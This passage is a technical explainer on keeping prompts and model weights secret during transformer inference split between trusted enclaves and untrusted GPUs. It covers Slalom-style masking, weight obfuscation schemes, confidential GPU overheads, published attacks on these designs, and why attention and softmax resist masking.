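# Protecting attention and softmax in transformer inference on partly untrusted hardware

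## What is protected, from whom, and with what hardware?

In transformer inference on partly untrusted hardware, a language model runs on a machine with a small trusted processor and a fast untrusted one. The trusted processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), holds the secrets. The untrusted one, called the accelerator and usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does most of the arithmetic. The enclave disguises the data before handing a calculation to the accelerator, which is called offloading, and removes the disguise from the result.

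The approach was developed for image-recognition networks. Most of their work consists of multiplying data by fixed matrices, which an enclave can hand over to untrusted hardware with little overhead, and the remaining steps need little enough computation for the enclave to do them itself. The approach is less suited to transformers, the design behind today's large language models, because their central operation, attention, multiplies two secret matrices and then applies softmax, a nonlinear function. Researchers have published several ways to protect these steps, but other researchers have broken some of them.

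### A transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. For n tokens, these lists form the n rows of a matrix H, called the hidden states. The model passes H through a stack of layers that share one design. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

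Attention starts with three linear layers, that is, multiplications by weight matrices that stay fixed after training:

Q = H · W_Q,  K = H · W_K,  V = H · W_V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, one of each per token. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score. The higher the score, the more the other token's value counts in the result:

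Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query, and QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Since a token may use only itself and earlier tokens, the model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity. In each row, softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, so that the scores 2, 1 and 0 become the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each token. A program can also compute the exponentials first, then their row sums and their product with V, and divide last.

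A layer runs this calculation in several parallel units called heads, each with its own smaller Q, K and V. It joins their results and multiplies them by another fixed matrix, the output projection. The feed-forward part multiplies by more fixed matrices, with a simple non-linear function between them.

The Q, K and V projections, the output projection and most of the feed-forward part multiply the data by fixed matrices. An enclave can protect the data in these steps by adding random numbers, called a mask, beforehand and removing their effect afterwards. In QKᵀ and the product with V, however, both factors are computed from the user's text.

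Inference has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. The number of scores grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt of 6,000 tokens produces 36 million scores per head in every layer. During decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a single new query, key and value, and compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens. It stores the earlier keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

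The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of users. It can outgrow the GPU's memory, and serving systems then move part of it to the host computer (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*). Attackers can also target the cache. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) cites LeftoverLocals, an attack that intercepted cached data in a GPU's local memory and reconstructed a model's responses from it.

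### Enclaves and attestation

*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as isolated, verifiable execution in protected memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can access. Four products recur in the literature. Intel SGX protects a region of memory belonging to a single program. Arm TrustZone, common in mobile devices, divides the processor into a normal world and a secure one. Intel TDX and AMD SEV protect an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

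Remote attestation lets a remote user check that isolation is switched on before relying on it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it loads. It signs the measurement with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and only then sends secrets such as a prompt or the key to an encrypted model. In AMD's version, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), a security processor on each chip signs the attestation report locally with keys unique to that chip.

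Attestation moves trust from the cloud company to the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the current version of AMD's technology, lists what the user must still believe: that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The user need not trust anything else in the cloud. The protection covers only the environment in which a program runs, so a program that leaks its own secrets will still leak them inside an enclave.

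Memory used to be the main obstacle to running large models this way. SGX protects only a small area of memory, and a program that exceeds it has to move encrypted pages in and out, which slows it down badly. TDX and SEV removed most of that difficulty because their protected memory can reach terabytes, according to Chen and colleagues.

CPUs are still much slower than GPUs. Chen and colleagues report that an NVIDIA H20 GPU performs over 145 trillion arithmetic operations per second and has up to 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while modern server CPUs perform around 1.2 trillion operations and have up to 500 gigabytes per second. The GPU is therefore about 120 times faster at arithmetic but has only 8 times the bandwidth. Running in a CPU enclave slows prefill the most, because prefill consists of large matrix products. It slows attention during decoding less, because most of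 that time goes to reading the KV cache, which depends on bandwidth.

Moving data between the two processors also takes time. An ordinary GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory, so the enclave first copies the data into a shared area. The data then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. Chen and colleagues cite measurements on TDX in which transfers that needed such extra copies reached only 50–75% of the speed of direct ones. A scheme that moves little data between the enclave and the GPU therefore has an advantage over one that sends every attention score.

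### Three goals and their attackers

One goal is to hide the user's data from the operator, meaning whoever runs the server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an unprotected machine, the prompt, the generated text, the KV cache and the weights are unencrypted in the host's memory and on its internal links. The hypervisor, the operating system, another customer with enough privileges or someone with physical access to the machine could read them.

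Researchers often treat this attacker as honest-but-curious, meaning that the operator follows the protocol but records everything visible. In Belikov and Fedotov's system, GELO, the attacker tries to reconstruct the prompt. They can read all of the accelerator's memory in real time and observe every transfer to and from it. They also know the model's design, its weights and the whole protocol, except for the random secrets that the enclave draws afresh. It is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the weights of any model that the public can download.

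**Hiding the model's weights from the device owner.** A company may want to run its model on a customer's phone or server without giving the model away. The attacker is the device owner, who chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can inspect everything outside the enclave, including the accelerator's memory and the traffic to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring traffic on memory and PCIe connections. If the owner is also the user, the prompt needs no protection from this attacker.

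Systems with this goal often use weight obfuscation, a secret transformation of the weights whose effect on the result the enclave can undo. But no enclave prevents every kind of copying. Mo and colleagues describe model stealing through queries alone, in which an attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains an imitation on them.

An honest-but-curious operator doesn't change any numbers, but Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who can tamper with intermediate results or the model's output by controlling privileged software on the host or exploiting a flaw in it. They are especially concerned about edge clouds, where third parties close to the user supply the computing power. To detect such tampering, the enclave needs an integrity check, a test that finds wrong results with less computation than repeating the calculation.

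A system can meet one of these goals without meeting another. VeriAttn, by Chen and colleagues, checks results but treats the secrecy of prompts and weights as a separate problem. GELO hides the prompt but assumes that the accelerator computes correctly. Enclaves and confidential GPUs do not guarantee that the service stays available, because an operator can always switch the machine off.

Cryptography can keep data secret without an enclave. Homomorphic encryption lets an untrusted server compute on encrypted data. Multi-party computation splits the data into shares among several parties, who compute the result together and learn nothing about the data as long as they do not collude. Belikov and Fedotov judge both to be 10 to 100 times too slow for interactive use, which explains the interest in hardware.

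### Confidential GPUs

The most direct alternative to splitting the work is to bring the accelerator inside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with its own TEE in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and the messages between software and hardware.

The GPU cannot protect the data alone. It works with a TDX or SEV virtual machine, which holds the data first and configures the GPU, and the two encrypt what they exchange over PCIe. Data in the GPU's memory must be unencrypted while the GPU computes, so protection there depends on blocking outside access to that memory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe it. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

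Attestation also covers the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks a signed report from the GPU and measurements from the processor's enclave against known-good values. This check typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests.

Such GPUs became easier to rent during 2025 and 2026. Google Cloud's *Release notes* show that a confidential machine with one H100 became generally available in July 2025, and a machine with an RTX PRO 6000, from the newer Blackwell generation, followed in August 2026. By December 2026 NVIDIA supported confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and offered a Rubin rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form a single protected domain.

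In October 2026 NVIDIA also launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on other companies' dedicated servers. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the cloud providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

Measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 with TDX at a fixed rate of requests, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode increased the wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reduced total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B (about 15%) and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 17%). Wang, Waqas and Smith report these losses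 as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential rate. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than without it.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured much lower overhead on the newer B200: 1–3% with well-configured software, against 30–40% with standard settings. They traced the difference to how the CPU submits work to the GPU. Each submission took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it, so an artificial decoding step with about 181 submissions took 2.41 times as long under protection. When they recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, it took only 1.04 times as long. Arithmetic on the GPU took almost no extra time, but encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed a large model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

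NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected speed. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on the B300, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on load and prompt length. Software settings may explain part of the larger losses on the H100, but Wang and his co-authors did not profile the individual components, so this is unconfirmed. Given these figures, an operator who can run the whole job on well-configured Blackwell GPUs has little reason to split it for speed.

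Many operators cannot serve all their traffic from confidential GPUs. Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO for a cluster with a few confidential H200 GPUs and a larger pool of L40S cards that lack confidential computing. Privacy rules forbid plain hidden states on the L40S cards, and using the H200s alone would limit what the cluster can serve. The "enclave" in their design is therefore a confidential GPU rather than a slow processor.

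NVIDIA's *Supported platforms* requires confidential mode on every GPU in a host that uses NVIDIA's container setup, so one machine cannot mix GPUs with and without it. Smaller machines may not support confidential computing at all. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* states that the DGX Spark desktop computer does not, even though its chip contains a Blackwell GPU. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about edge clouds, whose owners have tight budgets and many kinds of GPU.

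Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK* (2026), surveyed 51 academic designs for accelerator TEEs and concluded that such TEEs are not yet widely used. Of the 51 designs, 43 suit only one type of accelerator, and only 12 have public source code. Splitting the work between the processor and the GPU has fewer hardware requirements. VeriAttn, for instance, needs a TDX or SEV processor but works with any GPU.

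### The assumption that the enclave holds

Every system that splits the work this way relies on the enclave to keep its secrets and compute correctly. Belikov and Fedotov state this assumption openly. They leave out of scope physical attacks and side channels inside the enclave, which leak information through traces such as the timing of memory accesses.

Recent attacks show that the assumption can fail. TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both from 2025, extract secrets with a device that the attacker attaches to the machine's memory, and SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen through TEE.fail can also compromise NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Guarded data centres resist such attacks better, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, so the assumption is weakest where the attacker owns the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also reports an attack that uses only software to extract a root attestation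 secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

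## How can an untrusted processor compute a linear layer without seeing the secret?

A linear layer multiplies its input X by a fixed weight matrix W. For any matrix R of the same shape as X,

(X + R)W = XW + RW

Because (X + R)W = XW + RW, an enclave can add a mask of random numbers R to the input X, have the accelerator multiply the sum by the weights W, and subtract RW from the result. The accelerator does the heavy multiplication but never receives X. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses this identity in a complete system for image-recognition networks, and many later designs borrow from it.

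Slalom hides the user's data but not the weights, which the accelerator needs in plain form. Systems that protect the weights use weaker obfuscation, because the enclave has to undo it with little computation while the user waits.

### Slalom, step by step

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which masks cannot hide completely. No probability distribution spreads evenly over all real numbers, so a masked value reveals a little about the original. Slalom instead uses finite-field arithmetic, which works with whole numbers modulo a prime p, so values wrap round to zero when they reach p.

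Slalom converts a number to an integer by multiplying it by 2⁸ = 256 and rounding. An input of 0.3 becomes 77 and a weight of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product, 24,640, contains the factor 256 twice, so the enclave divides by 256 once and rounds to 96, which represents 96/256 = 0.375, the correct product.

The prime is 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. It has to be larger than any value that occurs in the network, since a larger value would wrap around and give a wrong result. It also has to stay below 2²⁴, because single-precision floating-point hardware can represent every whole number exactly only up to that limit. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested.

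Each layer then takes five steps:

1. Before any input arrives, the enclave draws a random mask R and computes RW.
2. When the input X arrives, the enclave sends X + R to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator returns (X + R)W.
4. The enclave subtracts RW, which leaves XW.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear function that follows the layer, and repeats the procedure for the next layer with a new mask.

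Slalom can also verify the accelerator's answer with Freivalds' check, a quick randomised test of a matrix product. The non-linear functions stay in the enclave because they do not split into a part for X and a part for R. In VGG16, a large image network of the time, they made up only about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread.

In a small example modulo 97, the secret input is x = (3, 5) and the weights are W = (2, 4), so the correct answer is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The enclave draws the mask r = (10, 20) and computes 10·2 + 20·4 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. It sends x + r = (13, 25) to the accelerator, which computes 13·2 + 25·4 = 126 and returns 29, which is 126 modulo 97. The enclave subtracts 3 and gets 26.

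The accelerator has received the weights and the pair (13, 25). The input could have been (3, 5) with the mask (10, 20), or (50, 0) with the mask (60, 25). Each of the 97² = 9,409 possible inputs has exactly one mask that turns it into (13, 25), so if the enclave draws all masks with equal probability, the pair reveals nothing about the input. Cryptographers call such a mask a one-time pad. The returned 29 reveals nothing more, because the accelerator computed it from the weights and the pair.

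The mask must be uniform, with every value equally likely. If the enclave only drew numbers from 0 to 9, a masked value of 13 would show that the original lay between 4 and 13. The enclave must also use each mask only once. Suppose it masked a second input, (4, 9), with the same (10, 20) and sent (14, 29). The attacker could subtract the first message from the second to get (1, 4), the difference between the two inputs.

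In practice, Slalom's enclave generates its masks from a short secret seed with a cipher. The secrecy of the input therefore depends on the strength of the cipher, and Tramèr and Boneh proved the protocol private assuming the cipher is secure. The seed also saves space because the enclave can regenerate R when needed and store only RW.

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA Titan XP GPU, comparing it with running the whole network in the enclave on one thread. With masked inputs, throughput rose 13.0-fold for VGG16 and 5.0-fold for a modified version of MobileNet, a network for small devices. Adding the integrity check reduced these gains to 10.7-fold and 4.1-fold. ResNet models gained between 4.4-fold and 9.0-fold with both protections, but these timings came from a preliminary implementation that did not properly construct the unmasking terms.

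These figures are now mainly of historical interest. VGG16 takes up about 500 MB, but the enclave had only 128 MB of protected memory, which greatly slowed the version that ran entirely in the enclave. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, and Slalom recovered only part of that difference. Arithmetic modulo p required slower double-precision operations on the GPU, more than 50 MB of data passed between the processors for each image, and the enclave had to load the prepared terms from memory or disk.

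### The cost of preparing masks

Slalom's reported speeds exclude the preparation step, in which the enclave computes RW. This takes as much work as computing XW, and the enclave has to do it alone because an accelerator with access to R could remove the mask. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, in *Slalom at the Carnival*, point out that preparation and inference together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave.

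Slalom therefore saves time only when the enclave has quiet periods in which to prepare. Tramèr and Boneh had in mind data that arrive at irregular intervals but need fast processing when they do. The operator must estimate how many inputs will come, and a busy service can run out of masks. Slalom's published code doesn't show how long preparation takes inside an enclave, because it computes the prepared terms outside. A comment in the code describes this as a simplification that is "obviously insecure".

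The prepared terms also take up space. Each is as large as the layer's output and can be used for only one input, so Slalom encrypts them and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. In a language model, every token needs its own terms. For example, the last feed-forward matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B turns 14,336 numbers per token into 4,096. At four bytes per number, the prepared term for this matrix takes up 16 KB per token in each layer, or half a megabyte per token across the model's 32 layers.

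Bruhns and colleagues proposed a variant of Slalom that moves most of the preparation to the accelerator. In a one-time setup, the accelerator generates n random vectors for each layer and multiplies each by W. The operator may see all these vectors and products. To make a mask, the enclave adds up a secret random selection of the vectors. It then adds up the corresponding products to get the prepared term.

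For instance, suppose the weights are (2, 4) and arithmetic is modulo 97. The products of the vectors (10, 20) and (50, 60) with the weights are 3 and 49. If the enclave selects both vectors, it adds them to get the mask (60, 80) and adds their products to get the prepared term 52, which is also the product of (60, 80) with the weights. The enclave needs only additions, and the rest of Slalom is unchanged.

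The operator knows the vectors but not the selection. Recovering a selection from its sum is the subset sum problem, and the security proof assumes that this problem is hard. Bruhns and colleagues concluded from the running time of the best attack they knew that 453 vectors give the usual 128-bit security. One setup with n vectors could serve for about 2^(n/2) masks before a selection is likely to recur.

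The saving depends on how much faster the accelerator is than the enclave. Bruhns and colleagues benchmarked matrix multiplication and found that an H100 GPU was 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as an SGX enclave with 128 threads. Dividing these ratios by 453, they estimated that preparation would become 2.2 to 11 times faster, but they did not time a complete system. A dishonest accelerator could supply false vectors or products, so an enclave that does not trust it to compute correctly has to check the setup too.

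### Four ways to disguise the weights

One way to hide the weights W is to mask them like the input. The accelerator would hold W + R and return XW + XR, and the enclave would subtract XR.

Slalom's enclave can compute RW before a request arrives because it already knows both factors. XR contains the user's input, so the enclave can only compute it after the request arrives. If R is dense, with a random number for every weight, computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW, so using the accelerator saves the enclave no work. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a dense mask self-defeating for this reason.

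A dense mask is also as large as the weights. Xiong, Sun and colleagues estimate in *LoRO* that the masks for a 7-billion-parameter model would fill several gigabytes, whereas enclaves on edge devices typically have at most 128 MB of secure memory.

Designers therefore choose transformations that the enclave can undo with little work. Zhou and colleagues examined seven published systems and found that each is built on one or more of four such transformations: permutation, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks.

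A weight matrix with the columns (2, 4) and (1, 3) can illustrate all four. With the input (3, 5), the correct results are 26 and 18. A permutation puts the columns in a secret order. If it swaps them, the accelerator returns 18 and 26, and the enclave swaps the results back. Scaling multiplies each column by a secret number. If the number for the first column is 10, the accelerator returns 260 for that column, and the enclave divides it by 10.

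A sparse mask adds random numbers to a small share of the weights. If it adds 7 to the weight 4, the first result becomes 61, and the enclave subtracts 5·7 = 35 to get 26.

A low-rank mask changes every weight, but its random numbers follow a pattern. In the simplest case, the enclave adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. With the vector (6, 9) and the multipliers 2 and 5, the columns become (14, 22) and (31, 48), and the accelerator returns 152 and 333. The enclave multiplies the input by the secret vector once, which gives 63, then subtracts 2·63 from the first result and 5·63 from the second, leaving 26 and 18. A mask of rank r uses r such vectors and can be written as the product ABᵀ of two thin matrices. The enclave computes (XA)Bᵀ without building the full mask.

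The following figures come from Zhou and colleagues' formulas for resource use, applied to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. The 1% share and the rank of 8 are only illustrations.

| Disguise | What the accelerator holds | What the enclave does | Multiplications or divisions in the enclave, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense mask | W + R | subtracts XR | 16.8 million |
| Permutation | W with its columns reordered | restores the order | none |
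| Scaling | W with each column multiplied by a secret number | divides each result | 4,096 |
| Sparse mask on 1% of the weights | W + S | subtracts XS | about 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask of rank 8 | W + ABᵀ | subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | about 66,000 |

The disguises that need little computation leave more of the original weights intact than a dense mask would. Permutation and scaling never mix columns, and a sparse mask leaves most weights unchanged. Researchers have since used this leftover structure to break several systems that rely on these disguises.

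### The systems that use them

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for edge devices that uses the simplest form of scaling. The enclave multiplies all the weights of an operation by one secret number and later divides the result by that number. Some non-linear functions can also run on the accelerator in this way. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying all its inputs by a positive number multiplies its outputs by the same number.

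By default, SOTER offloads each suitable operation with 80% probability and keeps the first two operations in the enclave. Shen and colleagues noticed that splitting the work this way can leak the secret numbers. When the enclave removes the scaling, applies a simple function such as ReLU and sends the result back, an attacker can compare the data sent to the enclave with the data it returns and work out the factor. The enclave therefore scales its own results with further secret numbers before sending them. On six networks, including a transformer, SOTER took up to 72.6% less time than a system that ran everything in the enclave, with no loss of accuracy.

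Zhou and colleagues' scaling category also includes *TSQP* (2025), a system for quantised networks, whose weights are low-precision numbers. They list TransLinkGuard, a system for language models, under permutation and NNSplitter under sparse masks.

LoRO uses low-rank masks, which are intended to change every weight, as a dense mask does, without the overhead of removing a dense mask. Xiong and colleagues report an average latency of 1.49×, compared with 112× for running the model entirely in the enclave, and no loss of accuracy.

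*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identified a weakness shared by earlier lightweight schemes and then proposed ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak combines three of the transformations by scaling every column, adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each, and then shuffling the columns. To undo this, the enclave restores the order, subtracts the effect of the secret vector and divides by the scaling factors.

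*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an older system for image networks on phones, applies random masks to the weights without making the enclave compute the masks' effect. The weights of an image network come in groups called kernels, which play the role of columns here. ShadowNet multiplies each kernel by a secret number and adds a random kernel from a small shared set. It then places the random kernels among the disguised ones and shuffles them all.

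In ShadowNet, a layer with 64 kernels becomes one with 76, of which 12 are purely random. The accelerator processes all 76 without receiving the information that identifies each one, and its output includes the effect of every mask. The enclave only has to select the matching mask results, subtract them from the masked outputs and divide by the secret scaling factors. The kernels are therefore protected by permutation, scaling and an additive mask whose rank is at most 12. More random kernels would improve protection but increase the accelerator's work.

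ShadowNet also masks the data between layers, as Slalom does, to hide it from the device owner. It uses fresh masks for every layer and every inference. The network's input and final output stay unmasked because the owner already knows them.

Sun and colleagues tested ShadowNet on a phone-class development board with Arm TrustZone, where trusted applications originally had only 14 MB of memory. Five networks running on the board's CPU took 60% to 160% longer with ShadowNet than without protection. MobileNet took an extra 252 milliseconds per image. Accuracy fell by about 1%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the conversion to whole numbers.

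Some systems never change the disguise, while others change it regularly, which is meant to stop an attacker from collecting many observations of the same secret. Zhou and colleagues put TSQP, TransLinkGuard and NNSplitter in the first group and SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak in the second.

Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient sequence of the four transformations, however long, is equivalent to adding one sparse and one low-rank mask, scaling the columns and shuffling them once. Successive permutations combine into a single permutation, and the same is true of scalings. Low-rank and sparse masks keep their structure when the columns are reordered or scaled. An attack on that general form therefore threatens every scheme built only from these four transformations.

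Wang, Guan and colleagues, who present a more recent design for language models in *SLIM*, write that schemes with security guarantees still lose much time in frequent exchanges with the enclave, while the schemes that run efficiently are insecure.

### Reusing a small set of masks

Systems that disguise the weights often also need input masks. In TransLinkGuard, the enclave has to put the data into a secret order before the last feed-forward matrix, and it adds a mask so that an observer cannot infer that order. For each mask m, the enclave later needs the product mW.

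Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the memory and time that fresh masks would require if the enclave computed this product on the spot. In LLaMA-3 8B, the matrix takes up 224 MB per layer when its weights are stored as 32-bit integers. The multiplication takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer in the enclave, or over two seconds per token. Newer enclaves have more memory, but that does not make the computation faster.

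A common solution is to store a few random vectors together with their products. At startup, the enclave prepares K vectors n₁ to n_K and the corresponding products n₁W to n_KW. For each new mask, it draws random coefficients α₁ to α_K and computes

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

The second line is just a weighted sum of stored results, so it requires no matrix multiplication. With K = 10, the memory for each layer of LLaMA-3 8B falls from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time falls from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds.

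In a complete run with a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer appeared after 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with stored ones. With eight requests at once, the system produced 0.5 tokens per second with fresh masks and 18.6 with stored ones. Saini and colleagues ran the enclave's code on a single thread, so a better implementation could shorten both times.

Other systems save time in similar ways. LoRO builds the weight masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces secure memory use from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. For integrity checks, SOTER stores ten test inputs with known answers for each offloaded operation and combines them to make new tests, because calculating new answers from scratch on the CPU can be up to 30 times slower.

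The enclave doesn't have enough memory to store many more vectors. Saini and colleagues calculate an upper limit of about 56 for LLaMA-3 8B in a 128 MB enclave, and the real number must be lower to leave room for other data. More vectors would also increase the work needed for each mask.

With ten stored vectors, all the masks lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. They are therefore far from uniform, so the security argument for Slalom's one-time masks no longer applies. Saini and colleagues exploited this regularity to break both a TransLinkGuard-like system and SOTER's integrity check.

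## Why does masking fail on attention and softmax?

Masking works for a linear layer because the enclave has the weights in advance and can multiply the masks by them to prepare the correction before the user's data arrive. In attention, both factors come from the user's text, so the enclave cannot compute the correction until the request is running. Softmax is non-linear, so subtraction cannot remove a mask that has passed through it. The attention scores passed to softmax are also so numerous that moving them between the processors takes a long time.

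### Two secret factors

To hide both the queries and the keys, the enclave can add a mask R to Q and a mask S to K. The accelerator then computes

(Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QSᵀ + RKᵀ + RSᵀ

To recover QKᵀ, the enclave has to subtract the other three terms. It can compute RSᵀ beforehand because it generated both masks. The cross terms, QSᵀ and RKᵀ, are each the product of a mask and a matrix computed from the user's text, so the enclave can't compute them until that text arrives.

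Single numbers show the problem. Suppose q = 3 and k = 5, so the correct product is 15, and the masks are r = 7 and s = 11. The enclave sends 10 and 16, and the accelerator returns 160. To recover the product, the enclave calculates

160 − 33 − 35 − 77 = 15

It could prepare 77, which is 7·11. But 33 is 3·11 and 35 is 7·5, and both contain a secret input.

Computing the cross terms in the enclave would take twice as much work as the product it is meant to offload. For n tokens and queries of length d, QKᵀ takes n²d multiplications, and each of the two cross terms takes just as many. The dense weight masks that Zhou and colleagues call self-defeating fail for the same reason.

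Masking only the queries does not help much. The accelerator would return QKᵀ + RKᵀ, and to remove the mask the enclave would still have to compute RKᵀ, which takes as much work as computing QKᵀ. The accelerator would also see the keys unmasked, and unmasked intermediate data can reveal a great deal. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the unmasked inputs that a split system would send to the GPU, and it reached almost 80% accuracy.

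The enclave could instead try to offload the cross terms too, but Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* why the obvious way to do this is unsafe. QSᵀ is the product of secret data and a matrix the enclave chose in advance, so it resembles a linear layer with S as the weights. The enclave could have the accelerator compute (Q + R)Sᵀ, then subtract the prepared RSᵀ. In the example, the accelerator would multiply 10 by 11, and the enclave would subtract 77 from 110 to get 33.

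But the accelerator would then hold both S and K + S, so it could subtract 11 from 16 to recover the key, 5. Xue and colleagues' system, TwinShield, hides scaled copies of the masks among the masked data instead of sending the masks openly.

The product of the attention weights with V has the same cross terms, because softmax computes the weights from one part of the secret data and V comes from another. Even RSᵀ, the term that the enclave can prepare, is as large as the whole matrix of scores because it has one entry for every pair of tokens, and the enclave needs a new one for every head, layer and prompt.

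### Softmax, step by step

In practice, before computing the exponentials in softmax, programs also find the largest score in each row and subtract it from every score in that row. They then compute the exponentials, sum them across the row and divide each one by the sum.

A mask added before attention or softmax cannot be removed by subtraction afterwards. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that, for an input x and a mask r, f(x + r) − f(r) generally differs from f(x) when f is not linear. For example, softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the masks 1, 3 and 0, the accelerator would receive 3, 4 and 0 and return 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. The softmax of the masks alone is 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. Subtracting it leaves 0.15, −0.12 and −0.03 instead of the correct weights.

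The exponentials are the most promising step to offload. Since eˣ⁺ʳ = eˣ · eʳ, an added mask becomes a factor that the enclave can divide out. If the score is 2 and the mask is 3, the accelerator returns e⁵ (about 148.4). The enclave divides this by e³ (about 20.1), which it computed in advance, to get e² (about 7.39). Xue and colleagues base their softmax protection on this identity.

The row sum is harder to unmask. In the three-score example, the masked exponentials add up to 75.7 and the true ones to 11.1. Each masked exponential contains a different factor, so the enclave cannot correct the sum with one number prepared in advance. It has to unmask every exponential before adding them up.

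Using the same mask for a whole row would solve this problem but reveal the weights. If the enclave added 5 to every score, the accelerator would receive 7, 6 and 5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the accelerator could compute the true weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without knowing the mask.

The program can't divide until it has the true sum, but the division need not take long if it comes after the product with V. With 6,000 tokens and value vectors of length 128, that order takes 768,000 divisions per head, compared with 36 million for dividing every weight.

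Finding the largest score takes very little arithmetic, but the accelerator cannot do it on masked scores. In the example, masking makes the second score the largest instead of the first. The enclave therefore has to search all the unmasked scores itself.

Programs subtract the row's maximum because exponentials can become too large for a computer's number formats. For example, e¹² exceeds 65,504, the largest 16-bit floating-point number, and e⁸⁹ exceeds the limit of the common 32-bit format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) describes softmax with this subtraction as the safe form and notes that all major machine-learning frameworks used it.

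After the subtraction, the largest exponential is e⁰ = 1, so none can overflow. Very small exponentials may still round to zero. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) explains that this does no harm because a term that small is negligible next to the 1 in the same sum.

### Uniform masks and the range of exponentials

The identity eˣ⁺ʳ = eˣ · eʳ holds for real numbers, but a mask r hides x completely only if r is uniform over a finite field, where the identity does not hold.

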